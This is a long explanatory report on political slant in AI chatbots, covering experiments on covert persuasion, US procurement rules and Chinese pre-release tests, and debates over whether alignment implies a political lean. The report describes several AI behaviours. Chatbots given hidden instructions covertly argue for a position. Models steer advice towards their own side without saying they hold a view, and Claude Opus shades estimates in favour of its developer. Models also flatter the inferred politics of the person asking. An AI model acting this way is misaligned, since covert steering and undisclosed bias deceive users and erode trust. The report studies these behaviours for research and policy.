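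One reason for the small effect is that UBI seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, four in ten never saw it mentioned. Being in the first group raised a person's chance of having at least one conversation with the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on people who actually received the argument was about

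0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The effect also did not clearly grow from one weekly survey to the next. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views did not shift more. Among people who had an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect was 0.099, about three times the average. This suggests that some of the influence fades within days, although people who talked about economics that day may differ from the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's 21-point effect immediately afterwards, so it may partly fade too.

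A smaller experiment within the study had a more worrying result. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden instruction can therefore have a lasting effect when the conversation is about the subject of that instruction.

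Users also noticed the covert arguments to some extent. They rated their chatbot as slightly more biased than users of the unmodified chatbot rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the experiment, but they were being paid to.

### Advice that favours the model's own side

A user who asks for advice has already raised the subject and may be ready to act on the answer. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested whether models push such users towards the models' own positions. They gave six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, on subjects from public policy to software design, and forced each model to choose a side. Then, in separate conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, to help a user think through a hypothetical question, or to advise a user who faced the decision personally. In the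 last two cases, the user said which side they leaned towards.

LLM graders scored every reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score means that it favoured the side the model had chosen. Let a be the score when the user leans towards the model's side and b the score when the user leans the other way. Two numbers then separate the model's influence from the user's:

own influence = (a + b) ÷ 2

user's influence = (a − b) ÷ 2

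Suppose a model has chosen to oppose rent control. If it fully agrees with every user, a is +4 and b is −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. If it argues against rent control whatever the user thinks, a and b are both +4, so its own influence is 4 and the user's is 0.

When asked to argue for a given side, all six models did so almost perfectly. The user's influence averaged 3.87, and the replies showed almost no trace of the models' own choice. When the models helped with a hypothetical question or gave advice, they moved towards their own side, some much more than others. The table describes their replies to hypothetical questions, and the percentages cover all subjects.

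| Model | On public policy | Replies that one-sidedly criticised the user's view | Of these, replies that stated a view as the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Usually gave no verdict | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | Pushed its own side | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Mostly followed the user | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Mostly followed the user | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Usually gave no verdict | 19% | 0% |
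| Ministral 14B | Mostly followed the user | 13% | 6% |

Replies criticised the user's view 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side and 16% when it had chosen the same one, which is good evidence that the models' own choices affected the help they gave. Overall, 85% of the critical replies did not say that the model had a view, but "covert" is too strong for some of them. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply, so users could see that it disagreed even though it didn't call the verdict its opinion.

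Because every model could argue either side when asked, Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training, deliberate or not, determines how strongly a model pushes its own side when it gives advice. They also reversed Qwen's internal signal for agreement with the user, which moved its average reply from +1.29 to −1.76. A developer could therefore presumably strengthen or remove the push without changing the prompt.

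Models pushed their own side least on public policy, and more than four times as hard on moral questions. The study measured only what models wrote, so it doesn't show whether users changed their minds. The closest evidence on that is Fisher and colleagues' budget task, in which 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion.

A model's preferences can also affect its factual estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 how likely the AI bubble was to burst. It gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose this influence. They found such biases were often small, but a user who sees only one estimate cannot tell that it is biased.

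### Whether it helps to know

Warning people about a slanted chatbot gives them some protection. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. Without a warning, participants' agreement with their original belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among participants first told that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

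Other warnings have had less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real personal conflicts with a chatbot that flattered them. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it, but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the 54% who recognised a model's slant were swayed about as much as those who did not, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

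A label warning that a chatbot favours the other party gives people a reason to argue with it. Labels could be least useful to people whose chatbot shares their politics, because those people may have less reason to argue with what they want to hear.

### From one point to an election

A small average effect can involve many people. Suppose that 10 million people vote in an election and 3 million of them use a chatbot that quietly favours one candidate. If half of these users already support that candidate, 1.5 million are left to persuade. If 1% of them, or 15,000 people, switch from the rival, the margin changes by 30,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points, which is enough to decide a very close race.

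The same calculation with the ends of the confidence interval gives anything from 48,000 votes moved against the chatbot's slant to 111,000 moved toward it. It also assumes that a result about UBI applies to candidates. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. Their participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to influence them than it would usually get. Voters also use rival chatbots, and in Convovo's test Grok and GPT recommended opposite parties, so some of the influence would cancel out.

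A slanted chatbot could also have an effect larger than 1 point. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company could.

### Which tuning is worrying

Given this evidence, the most worrying tuning is the kind that makes a model argue for one side once the user has raised the subject. The tenant who asks whether rent control is a good idea gets an answer that is entirely about rent control and looks like a neutral summary. Political conversations are a small share of use but still numerous. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues and only about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. The risk is probably greatest on obscure subjects, where people have few opinions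 of their own to weigh against the answer.

Slipping a political message into unrelated conversations, as Grok did in May 2025, looks like a poor way to persuade people, because subtle mentions have little effect and blatant ones attract attention. The usual left lean also has little persuasive effect on familiar issues, though Potter and colleagues' result is a reason to test how models discuss candidates. Tuning a model to present both sides seems fairly unlikely to sway people. When Aldahoul and colleagues gave a model that instruction, its effect on opinions was indistinguishable from that of no conversation.

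The effect of undisclosed steering in advice is still unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to give some people facing a real decision a model that favors one side, give others a model that doesn't, and compare what they decide.

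## Government rules on chatbots' politics in the United States and China

The United States and China have made rules about chatbots' politics before establishing how much slanted answers persuade people. The United States sets political conditions for models that federal agencies buy. China sets its own for chatbots that companies offer to the Chinese public, and requires tests of their answers before release.

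### The American order and its paperwork

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

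Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market, so a company that never sells to an agency can give its chatbot any politics. His first example of the problem was a model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. He blamed training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, but the historical errors were most likely a failure to control the model.

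The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, 120 days to write instructions. Its director, Russell Vought, signed them three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
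- a summary of the model, its training and its test scores, such as a system card;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three. For some uses, such as a chatbot that answers the public, an agency can also ask for the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal one. Read literally, the last item covers changes made to comply with California's rules as well as China's.

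Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They must put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones before extending them. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB renews it. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the memorandum bans no particular model. It also exempts models under free open-source licences. The rule is weakest for image generators, the kind of product in Trump's first example, because agencies need to follow it for them only "where practicable".

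National security systems are also exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them. The exemption covers particular systems, not whole departments, so a model that helps direct weapons is exempt but one that drafts routine letters for an Army office is not. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for such purchases and reminded them that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory. Buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

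### What a contracting officer does

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, sets out a procedure for applying the memorandum. The procedure would apply, for example, if the department wanted a chatbot to answer homeowners' questions about insulation and heat pumps.

The contracting officer first records that the purchase involves AI. The office that wants the chatbot then assesses its likely impact and what bias testing it needs. If the impact is high, the department's chief AI officer must agree in writing, and lawyers and security staff must review the purchase. The contracting officer then invites bids, which must include a plan for testing and reducing bias, and adds a standard clause on the two principles to the contract. Before the chatbot goes into service,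 the department requires tests of its accuracy, bias and security.

The contractor must repeat its checks every year and supply a summary if the officer asks for one. If the department finds a serious breach, it sends a written notice and sets a deadline for the contractor to fix the problem at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, switch off particular functions, record the failure against the company for future bids, or end the contract.

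The letter excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories, because the department has not yet worked out how to apply the principles to research. For now, the procedure therefore does not cover much of the department's most advanced AI work.

### "Intentionally encode"

The second sentence of the neutrality principle is the most important for political tuning. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless a user prompts the judgments or they are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user". If a federal housing office bought the rent-control chatbot, and it argued against rent control in what looked like a neutral summary, whether the developer had broken the rule would depend on that wording.

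If the slant came from raters who happened to prefer confident economics lectures, the developer didn't encode it intentionally. The office could still complain that the model is not a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, since the first sentence of the principle doesn't mention intent. But that sentence also describes models that "manipulate" responses, a word that usually implies intent.

The executive order seems to permit a slant if the chatbot's owner imposed it and published the instruction. It directs OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. It is less clear what counts as disclosure to the user. A system card in a contracting officer's file doesn't inform the clerk who types the question, and a prompt on GitHub is seen mainly by people who know to look there.

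If the owner ordered the slant and hid it, the developer has broken the rule. This is also the hardest case to prove.

Under the Energy Department's clause, contractors' systems must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The only exception is when a user explicitly asks for a perspective.

| The chatbot's slant | Executive order | Energy Department clause |
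|---|---|---|
| Unintended | Probably allowed, though the first sentence is ambiguous | Breach, if systematic |
| Intended and disclosed | Allowed, if users can readily find it | Breach, unless the user asked for it |
| Intended and hidden | Breach | Breach |

The department's version judges results, so it avoids the question of intent. Because chatbots usually lean left, it could also put most of the market in breach, at least on forced-choice tests. The outcome would also depend on which test is used, since tests of the same model can disagree as much as those of Grok 4.3 did.

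The order's version requires evidence of what the developer intended, and a biased answer alone doesn't provide it. The system prompt can show intent, and an agency may request it, but it is not among the four standard items. If the slant was added by fine-tuning, the evidence would be in sample answers, instructions to raters and internal messages, none of which M-26-04 specifically calls for. A company that wanted to deceive the government could therefore supply every standard document without revealing the slant.

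The best evidence would probably come from an employee. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that vendors who fail to meet important requirements risk liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly deceive the government to get paid and allows insiders to sue on its behalf. This gives employees a reason to come forward and companies a reason to record why they changed a model.

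The order also doesn't specify whether a developer encodes a judgment if it leaves in place a political lean that it knows about and could reduce. A court could reasonably decide either way.

### A clause for the whole government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, worked on its own clause for most of 2026. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), left out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can find. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, by the lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), explains that the June draft listed the ways a contractor might embed a judgment, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The draft therefore covered nearly every method of political tuning in use.

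Both drafts let the government test models for bias with benchmarks that it need not disclose. Secrecy prevents companies from training their models to pass the test, but it also makes the results hard to dispute. The June draft required the government to explain why it was ending a contract, which would help a contractor that couldn't otherwise tell why it had failed.

Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that contractors such as Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had serious complaints about the June draft, including its neutrality principles. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement called the neutrality standard subjective and untestable, and asked for objective criteria or an established method of evaluation. It also argued that no current model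 can always be truthful, since they all sometimes invent facts.

The Coalition's best point concerns companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies control their own system prompts and sources, but a political lean usually comes from training they had no part in. Under the June draft, a company could follow every instruction and still have to pay for the system's removal. The Coalition wanted contractors to be liable only for faults caused by their own actions. That would be fairer to contractors, but it could leave an agency with a slanted model that nobody is obliged to fix.

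GSA issued the final clause as a temporary departure from its regulations so that it could use the clause immediately while formal rulemaking follows, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots and other products where a language model is a significant feature and handles government data, and it overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

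### The case for the rule, and the pressure on companies

Any customer may specify what it buys, and a government has better reasons than most to insist on neutrality, because its staff serve people of every party and a citizen who asks an agency's chatbot about a benefit can't go to a rival agency instead. Trump's order also rests on the claim that built-in ideology makes answers less accurate, which is sometimes true, as Gemini's inaccurate pictures of soldiers showed. The disclosure route is moderate, since it leaves companies free to hold a view as long as they don't hide it. Agencies can also now demand system prompts that most companies keep private.

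The objection is that the same government decides which views count as ideology. DEI is the only dogma that the order names, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called it the main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The order's description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and debate. A model that sets out the evidence on discrimination when asked why two groups have different rates of home ownership would be following the first principle, but a hostile official could say that it was breaking the second.

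A company can avoid this risk by making its model say less about discrimination. If it sells the same model to everyone, private users get the more cautious answers too. Such pressure can work without any official ordering a particular answer. Crowell & Moring note that the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, and call the memorandum its most significant regulation of AI up to then.

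The detailed rules mostly use softer language than the order. M-26-04 quotes the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and uses "woke" only when giving the order's title. GSA's March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion again, but the June draft dropped the phrase. The Energy Department's clause refers to any party, ideology or viewpoint, so on paper it protects liberals as much as conservatives. A later administration could use the same wording against a chatbot that leans right. Only officials' choice of which companies to pursue will show whether they apply it evenly.

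### Grok as a test of enforcement

Grok was the obvious first case. In August 2025, a coalition led by Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked OMB to block Grok's use in government. GSA instead signed an agreement that made Grok available to every federal agency. In a second letter, Public Citizen (2025) said that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the order. In a later letter, Public Citizen also cited the chatbot's sexual images of people who had not consented, and again asked for Grok to be suspended. A member of the coalition argued in Lawfare that OMB's guidance seems to accept certain biases, citing Grok's remarks on "white genocide" and the Holocaust.

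The coalition's strongest argument is based on the truth-seeking principle, because a model whose answers cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll violates that principle whatever xAI intended. An agency could reply that those answers came from Grok's public account in 2025, and that the agency is buying a different version with different instructions. Given the business version's results in The New York Times' test, the agency might be right, but only published tests of the version the government uses could confirm it.

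No agency is yet known to have cancelled a contract over political bias, and no company is known to have sued over the principles. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so groups like Public Citizen can write letters but can't sue under it. Companies have other ways to challenge the government, such as formally protesting a lost bid. So far the rule has affected paperwork and perhaps what developers do in private. Grok, which most people regard as Musk's political project, remains on the government's list.

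### China's rules and the test before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company or laboratory uses only internally.

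Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. Services must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The article also bans false and harmful information and requires measures against discrimination. Unlike Trump's order, it applies regardless of what the developer intended.

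In China, a service that could influence public opinion, such as a popular chatbot, must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. In February 2024, the technical committee for cybersecurity standards published the Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, which sets out how to do the assessment. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The figures below come from the 2024 document.

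Before collecting training text from a source, the developer checks a sample of it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The developer then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, the first group of which is violations of core socialist values. The developer asks the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

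Two further tests measure refusals. One uses questions the model should decline, and the other uses questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The developer draws at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should decline and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

A model that refused to discuss China at all would easily pass the first test but fail the second, which requires it to answer questions about the political system. Those answers also have to be acceptable. The standard therefore encourages developers to train models to express an approved view as well as to refuse some questions.

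The developer sends the regulator its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords, and officials can try the chatbot before they register it. After release, a company that finds illegal content must stop and remove it, correct the model with further training or other measures, and report it. A model can pass with up to 10% of its test answers unacceptable, so a careful company will also run filters on the live service.

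The standard lists kinds of forbidden content but not every forbidden question, so developers have to guess what officials will allow. Most will presumably guess strictly, because they may lose their registration if they are too lenient but only a few useful answers if they are too strict.

### The answers that result

Alali and colleagues give some idea of the outcome. DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on five of their questions: the treatment of minorities, human rights in Xinjiang, rule over Tibet, claims in the South China Sea and the construction of artificial islands. The other eight models all said that China was violating human rights in Xinjiang, but DeepSeek defended the government in all three wordings of the question. At least one wording reversed its answer on minorities.

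DeepSeek took a side on each question instead of declining to answer, as expected from a developer that has to limit refusals. But the researchers asked only five questions, all of them direct and inviting a choice. Other models also sometimes agreed with Beijing. Gemini and the French company Mistral's model supported China's rule over Tibet, and Mistral's also supported the artificial islands, though neither developer had to satisfy Chinese officials.

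The study can't show that the rules caused this. A Chinese developer would probably use more Chinese text and employ more Chinese raters even without inspections. DeepSeek V4 Flash's low compliance with China-critical requests in *InfoOps Bench* and the filter on Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the rules more closely, because those models treated the subject itself differently. Alali and colleagues also used DeepSeek's programming interface from outside China, so a rule written for the Chinese public can affect what foreigners read.

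### The two systems compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep partisan judgments out of models that agencies buy | Keep forbidden political content out of chatbots for the public |
| Method | Documents and contract terms, with penalties for uncorrected faults | Tests and registration before release, then removal and correction |
| Disclosure | To the agency, and partly to users | To the regulator |
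| Refusals | GSA's drafts barred those based on company policy | Required on forbidden subjects |

The most important difference between the two countries' rules is their reach. An American developer that rejects the neutrality principle loses federal sales but can still offer the same chatbot to everyone else, while a Chinese developer that rejects core socialist values has no lawful public market at home. Americans can choose between Grok and Claude, but Chinese users can't choose a registered chatbot with different politics.

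The two governments' methods are more alike than their aims. Both rely on terms that officials can interpret broadly, and both give companies a reason to avoid trouble by making their chatbots say less. The Energy Department's clause, like the Chinese standard, judges a model by its answers, regardless of what the developer intended. But an American contractor passes if its model treats opposing sides alike, whereas a Chinese company's model must not treat the Party's opponents as an equal side.

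The two governments also take opposite positions on refusals. Under GSA's March and June drafts, a model "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's discretionary policies, although the government could not demand retraining. A vendor might therefore have to remove a filter or instruction that blocks an official's request, but could leave in place refusals the model learned in training. The March draft also allowed the government to use a model for any lawful purpose, a condition Anthropic had resisted in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The June draft narrowed that licence to the purposes of each contract.

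Neither draft explains how the ban on refusals fits with neutrality. Anthropic trains Claude to withhold its opinion on abortion and gun control, which is both a company policy and a way of staying nonpartisan. An official who demanded Claude's opinion could call its silence a forbidden refusal, but if Claude gave its opinion, another official could call that a partisan judgment.

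## Alignment failure, safety risk or policy choice: the arguments

Governments have written rules for political tuning without agreeing on what kind of problem it is. Some people see it as a company's policy choice, some as evidence that companies can't control their models, and some as a danger even when companies control them perfectly. Others argue that training a model to behave well already gives it political leanings, so nobody can tune from a neutral starting point.

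### A quarrel over values

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano tried to keep alignment research out of arguments about what chatbots should say. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, he described alignment as the technical problem of getting an AI to try to do what its designer wants. His 2018 definition had referred to the operator, the person the AI works for. The change matters for chatbots because their designers and users may want different things.

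The argument that tuning is a policy choice follows almost directly from this definition. If alignment means trying to do what the designer wants, and a chatbot slants its answers because its designer wants a slant, then the chatbot is aligned. People who dislike the answers disagree with the designer's values, and technical research will not settle that disagreement. Christiano expected a solution to alignment to let developers decide whether their systems comment on current politics. Developers would make different choices, customers would use whichever AI they liked, and legislators would set limits. As an alignment researcher, he took no side on those decisions.

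He also had a practical reason for the distinction. He feared that if companies presented timid, inoffensive chatbots as the great success of alignment, people annoyed by them would turn against the research that might prevent an irreversible catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction. He put the risk of such a catastrophe at around 10–20%.

Critics ask who gets to choose an aligned system's goals. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of aligned systems as pursuing what "the people building them are seeking to achieve", and points out that the builders are mostly private companies. A reader of Christiano's post complained that AI developers did not share his values, so an AI aligned with them would definitely not do what he wanted, whereas an unaligned one might. Christiano replied that people who don't share your values can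 still build products you like, as happens in most markets.

Another reader made the better objection that only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and if they all gave their models the same ideology, they would have enormous cultural power even if competition kept their profits modest. Christiano thought that such collusion against customers' wishes would probably be illegal and would at least make the companies an obvious political target. He added that people who dislike how AI empowers their opponents should oppose AI development itself rather than hope nobody can control AI.

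So far, competition has produced some variety. Grok and OpenAI's GPT recommended opposite parties in the 2026 midterms, and Gab offers an openly conservative chatbot. Another commenter on Christiano's post said that when Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, some users were angry enough to consider training their own models, and at least one bought the hardware for it.

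But customers can only choose between slants they can see. A tenant who asks about rent control and gets what looks like a neutral summary has no reason to try a rival chatbot. An owner can also slant one chatbot without colluding with anyone. The market is therefore a reasonable answer to complaints about a slant only if the slant is announced.

Calling something a policy choice also doesn't put it beyond criticism. Christiano's definition doesn't cover which values a designer should have, a question Iason Gabriel takes up. One method he discusses is to ask which principles people would accept if they did not know their own position in society. The disguised rent-control summary fails this test, but an announced slant may pass it. Someone who might turn out to be either the owner or the tenant could easily accept a rule that lets the owner sell an openly partisan chatbot.

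### Getting something nobody asked for

The policy-choice argument assumes that the developer got what it wanted. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?*, a newsletter article written during the Gemini row, disputes this. It argues that Google's decision to prioritize diversity was debatable, but that nobody at Google wanted images of Indian Vikings or Black medieval kings of Britain.

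The article calls the result specification gaming. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective" without achieving the intended outcome. Gemini satisfied the request for diversity but missed its purpose. The article compares this with a chess robot that broke a finger because it couldn't handle an unexpected movement, and with a self-driving car that crashed into a truck it hadn't detected. It concludes that companies do not know how to steer their models reliably in any direction, and that close scrutiny has always found failures in edge cases.

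The term "specification gaming" may not fit Gemini exactly. It usually describes a learning system that finds a way to score well that its designers had not foreseen. For instance, a program trained to win a boat race by collecting points learned to circle the same few targets and never finish. If Gemini's errors came from prompt rewriting, the system found no loophole. One model added the descriptors it was instructed to add, another drew them, and the fault lay in the instruction. The term would fit better if raters had rewarded diverse pictures during training and the model had learned to produce them everywhere. The Algorithmic Bridge assumed that Google had used both human feedback and a system prompt. Google has not said enough to establish which process caused the historical errors, but they were a control failure in either case.

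A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that Gemini's pictures of soldiers were the result of a rushed product launch, and that we can learn very little about AI from them. Sergey Brin blamed the pictures mostly on "not thorough testing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. OpenAI later tested for exactly this error, and its next image generator mostly avoided it.

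For Gemini, that is largely right. It is less convincing for failures that are rare or that appear far from the change that caused them. If a tester sees no failures in n independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about

3 ÷ n

A company would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. It can automate that many tests, but only for kinds of requests that somebody has thought of. Few people would have expected that telling a chatbot to keep its replies engaging would contribute to its praising Hitler. A company that fine-tuned a model on economics might not check what the model now says about criminal justice. Brin suggested that the problem was wider than Gemini's pictures. According to Quartz, he said that anyone who deeply tests any text model, including ChatGPT and Grok, will find weird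 answers that feel far left.

Blaming a failure on carelessness is also little comfort, because companies release products in a hurry, and a method of control that works only when nobody is in a hurry will often fail. Haste causes failures in ordinary software too, but ordinary software does not usually reinterpret a one-line instruction in millions of different conversations.

A separate question is how much researchers can learn about catastrophic risk from such failures. Christiano called existing models misaligned in the sense that they often do things their designers didn't want, and he valued them as test cases for research. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, shared Christiano's worry about a backlash but, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, rejected the idea that work on existential risk has nothing to do with work on present systems. Political tuning gives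 researchers realistic examples of instructions that go wrong. They learn less from it about models that resist correction, because Google could stop Gemini from generating pictures of people and xAI could delete a line from a prompt.

### Must a well-behaved model lean left?

Christiano and the critics of Gemini's failures both treat alignment as a politically neutral technique for getting a model to do what somebody wants. Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart disagrees. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, he argues roughly as follows:

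1. Developers align models by training them to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Avoiding harm and treating people fairly are central to left-wing morality. Loyalty, authority and sanctity matter more to conservatives, and alignment guidelines leave them out.
3. An honest model accepts the best evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which the far right is more likely to reject.
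4. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left, and researchers who treat its lean as a defect are arguing against alignment.

Hagendorff cites research on governments and personality to connect harm avoidance with the left. Left-leaning governments tend to spend less on their armed forces, take part in more peace processes and reduce inequality, and liberal policies in American states are associated with longer lives. Liberals also score higher on openness and reflective thinking. He concedes that the patterns are not universal.

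These findings don't establish the premise. Lower military spending can reduce harm by helping to avoid a war, or increase it by making one more likely. Opponents of abortion consider it a grave harm, so an instruction to avoid harm can't settle the issue until someone decides who can be harmed. The personality research is even less relevant, because open-minded people can still be wrong about policies such as rent control.

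Conservatives also value fairness, but they often mean that everyone follows the same rules or that rewards match contributions. People on the left more often mean equal outcomes or redress for past discrimination. Training a model to be fair gives it a political lean only if the developer chooses between these meanings, perhaps without noticing. Developers also train for some conservative values. Hagendorff writes that leading companies, including Anthropic, do not instruct their models to honour authority or tradition, but Anthropic does train Claude to respect traditional values and institutions.

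His best premise is the one about truth. A model that gave climate-change denial the same weight as climate science would look more balanced but be less honest. But the beliefs he mentions are most common on the far right, and models also lean left on unions and welfare, where facts alone don't settle the argument. An honest summary of the evidence may also disappoint the left, as with rent control, whose supposed benefits most economists reject.

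Hagendorff also relies on the finding by Fulay and colleagues that training for truthfulness strengthened the left lean, which he attributes to the scientific consensus on subjects like climate and public health. That explanation fits their results badly, since the lean was strongest on labour unions. A better test of his premise would examine a model's factual errors, which should favour the right as often as the left if the model leans left only because it follows the evidence. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that studies of political lean usually measure the opinions a model expresses, not whether its politics distort its reasoning about checkable facts.

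Even if all three premises were true, "must" would be too strong, because some of the lean has nothing to do with harmlessness or honesty. Hagendorff says that political bias does not simply come from the training text and appears to enter during post-training, which would support his view that alignment causes it. But Ceron and colleagues found that the initial training text also leans left, and a model with no post-training can too.

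Tam's Llama, a small model, is a possible counterexample. After post-training, it wrote balanced answers, and almost all its internal partisan scores fell slightly on the Republican side of the dividing line.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that all six models it studied leaned left on three different tests, but that the lean depended on who seemed to be asking. When the researchers presented the asker as a conservative Republican, the answers moved right, and this shift was eight times as large as any shift to the left. Models that had leaned further left also tended to move further right, with a correlation of 0.80. With only six models, that correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right. Still, if truth or harm avoidance determined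 the answers, the asker's party should hardly matter.

Hagendorff could reply that models which adjust their answers to please people aren't honest, and so aren't properly aligned. But his claim would then be about ideal models, and the political lean of existing models would no longer be evidence for it. Political Consistency Training also counts against his claim, since it made a Qwen model more helpful while moving its policy preferences towards the centre.

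A weaker version of his argument still holds. Developers can't decide what counts as harmless without relying on values, and they shouldn't remove a lean by giving false claims equal weight. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, suggests one way to choose those values. It mentions Hagendorff's view that the lean needs no correction, and also measures models against the values of the German constitution, which belong to no particular party. This resembles Gabriel's search for principles people can share despite moral disagreements. A model held to that standard could reject an attack on human dignity without favouring a party, but the constitution doesn't settle what the model should say about most ordinary policies.

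### Approximate neutrality, or an honest position

If every method of alignment relies on some values, complete neutrality is impossible. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that any treatment of a political topic takes some kind of position. Staying silent also takes a position, because inaction can benefit whoever the status quo favours. Measuring neutrality has the same problem, because it requires first deciding what counts as neutral.

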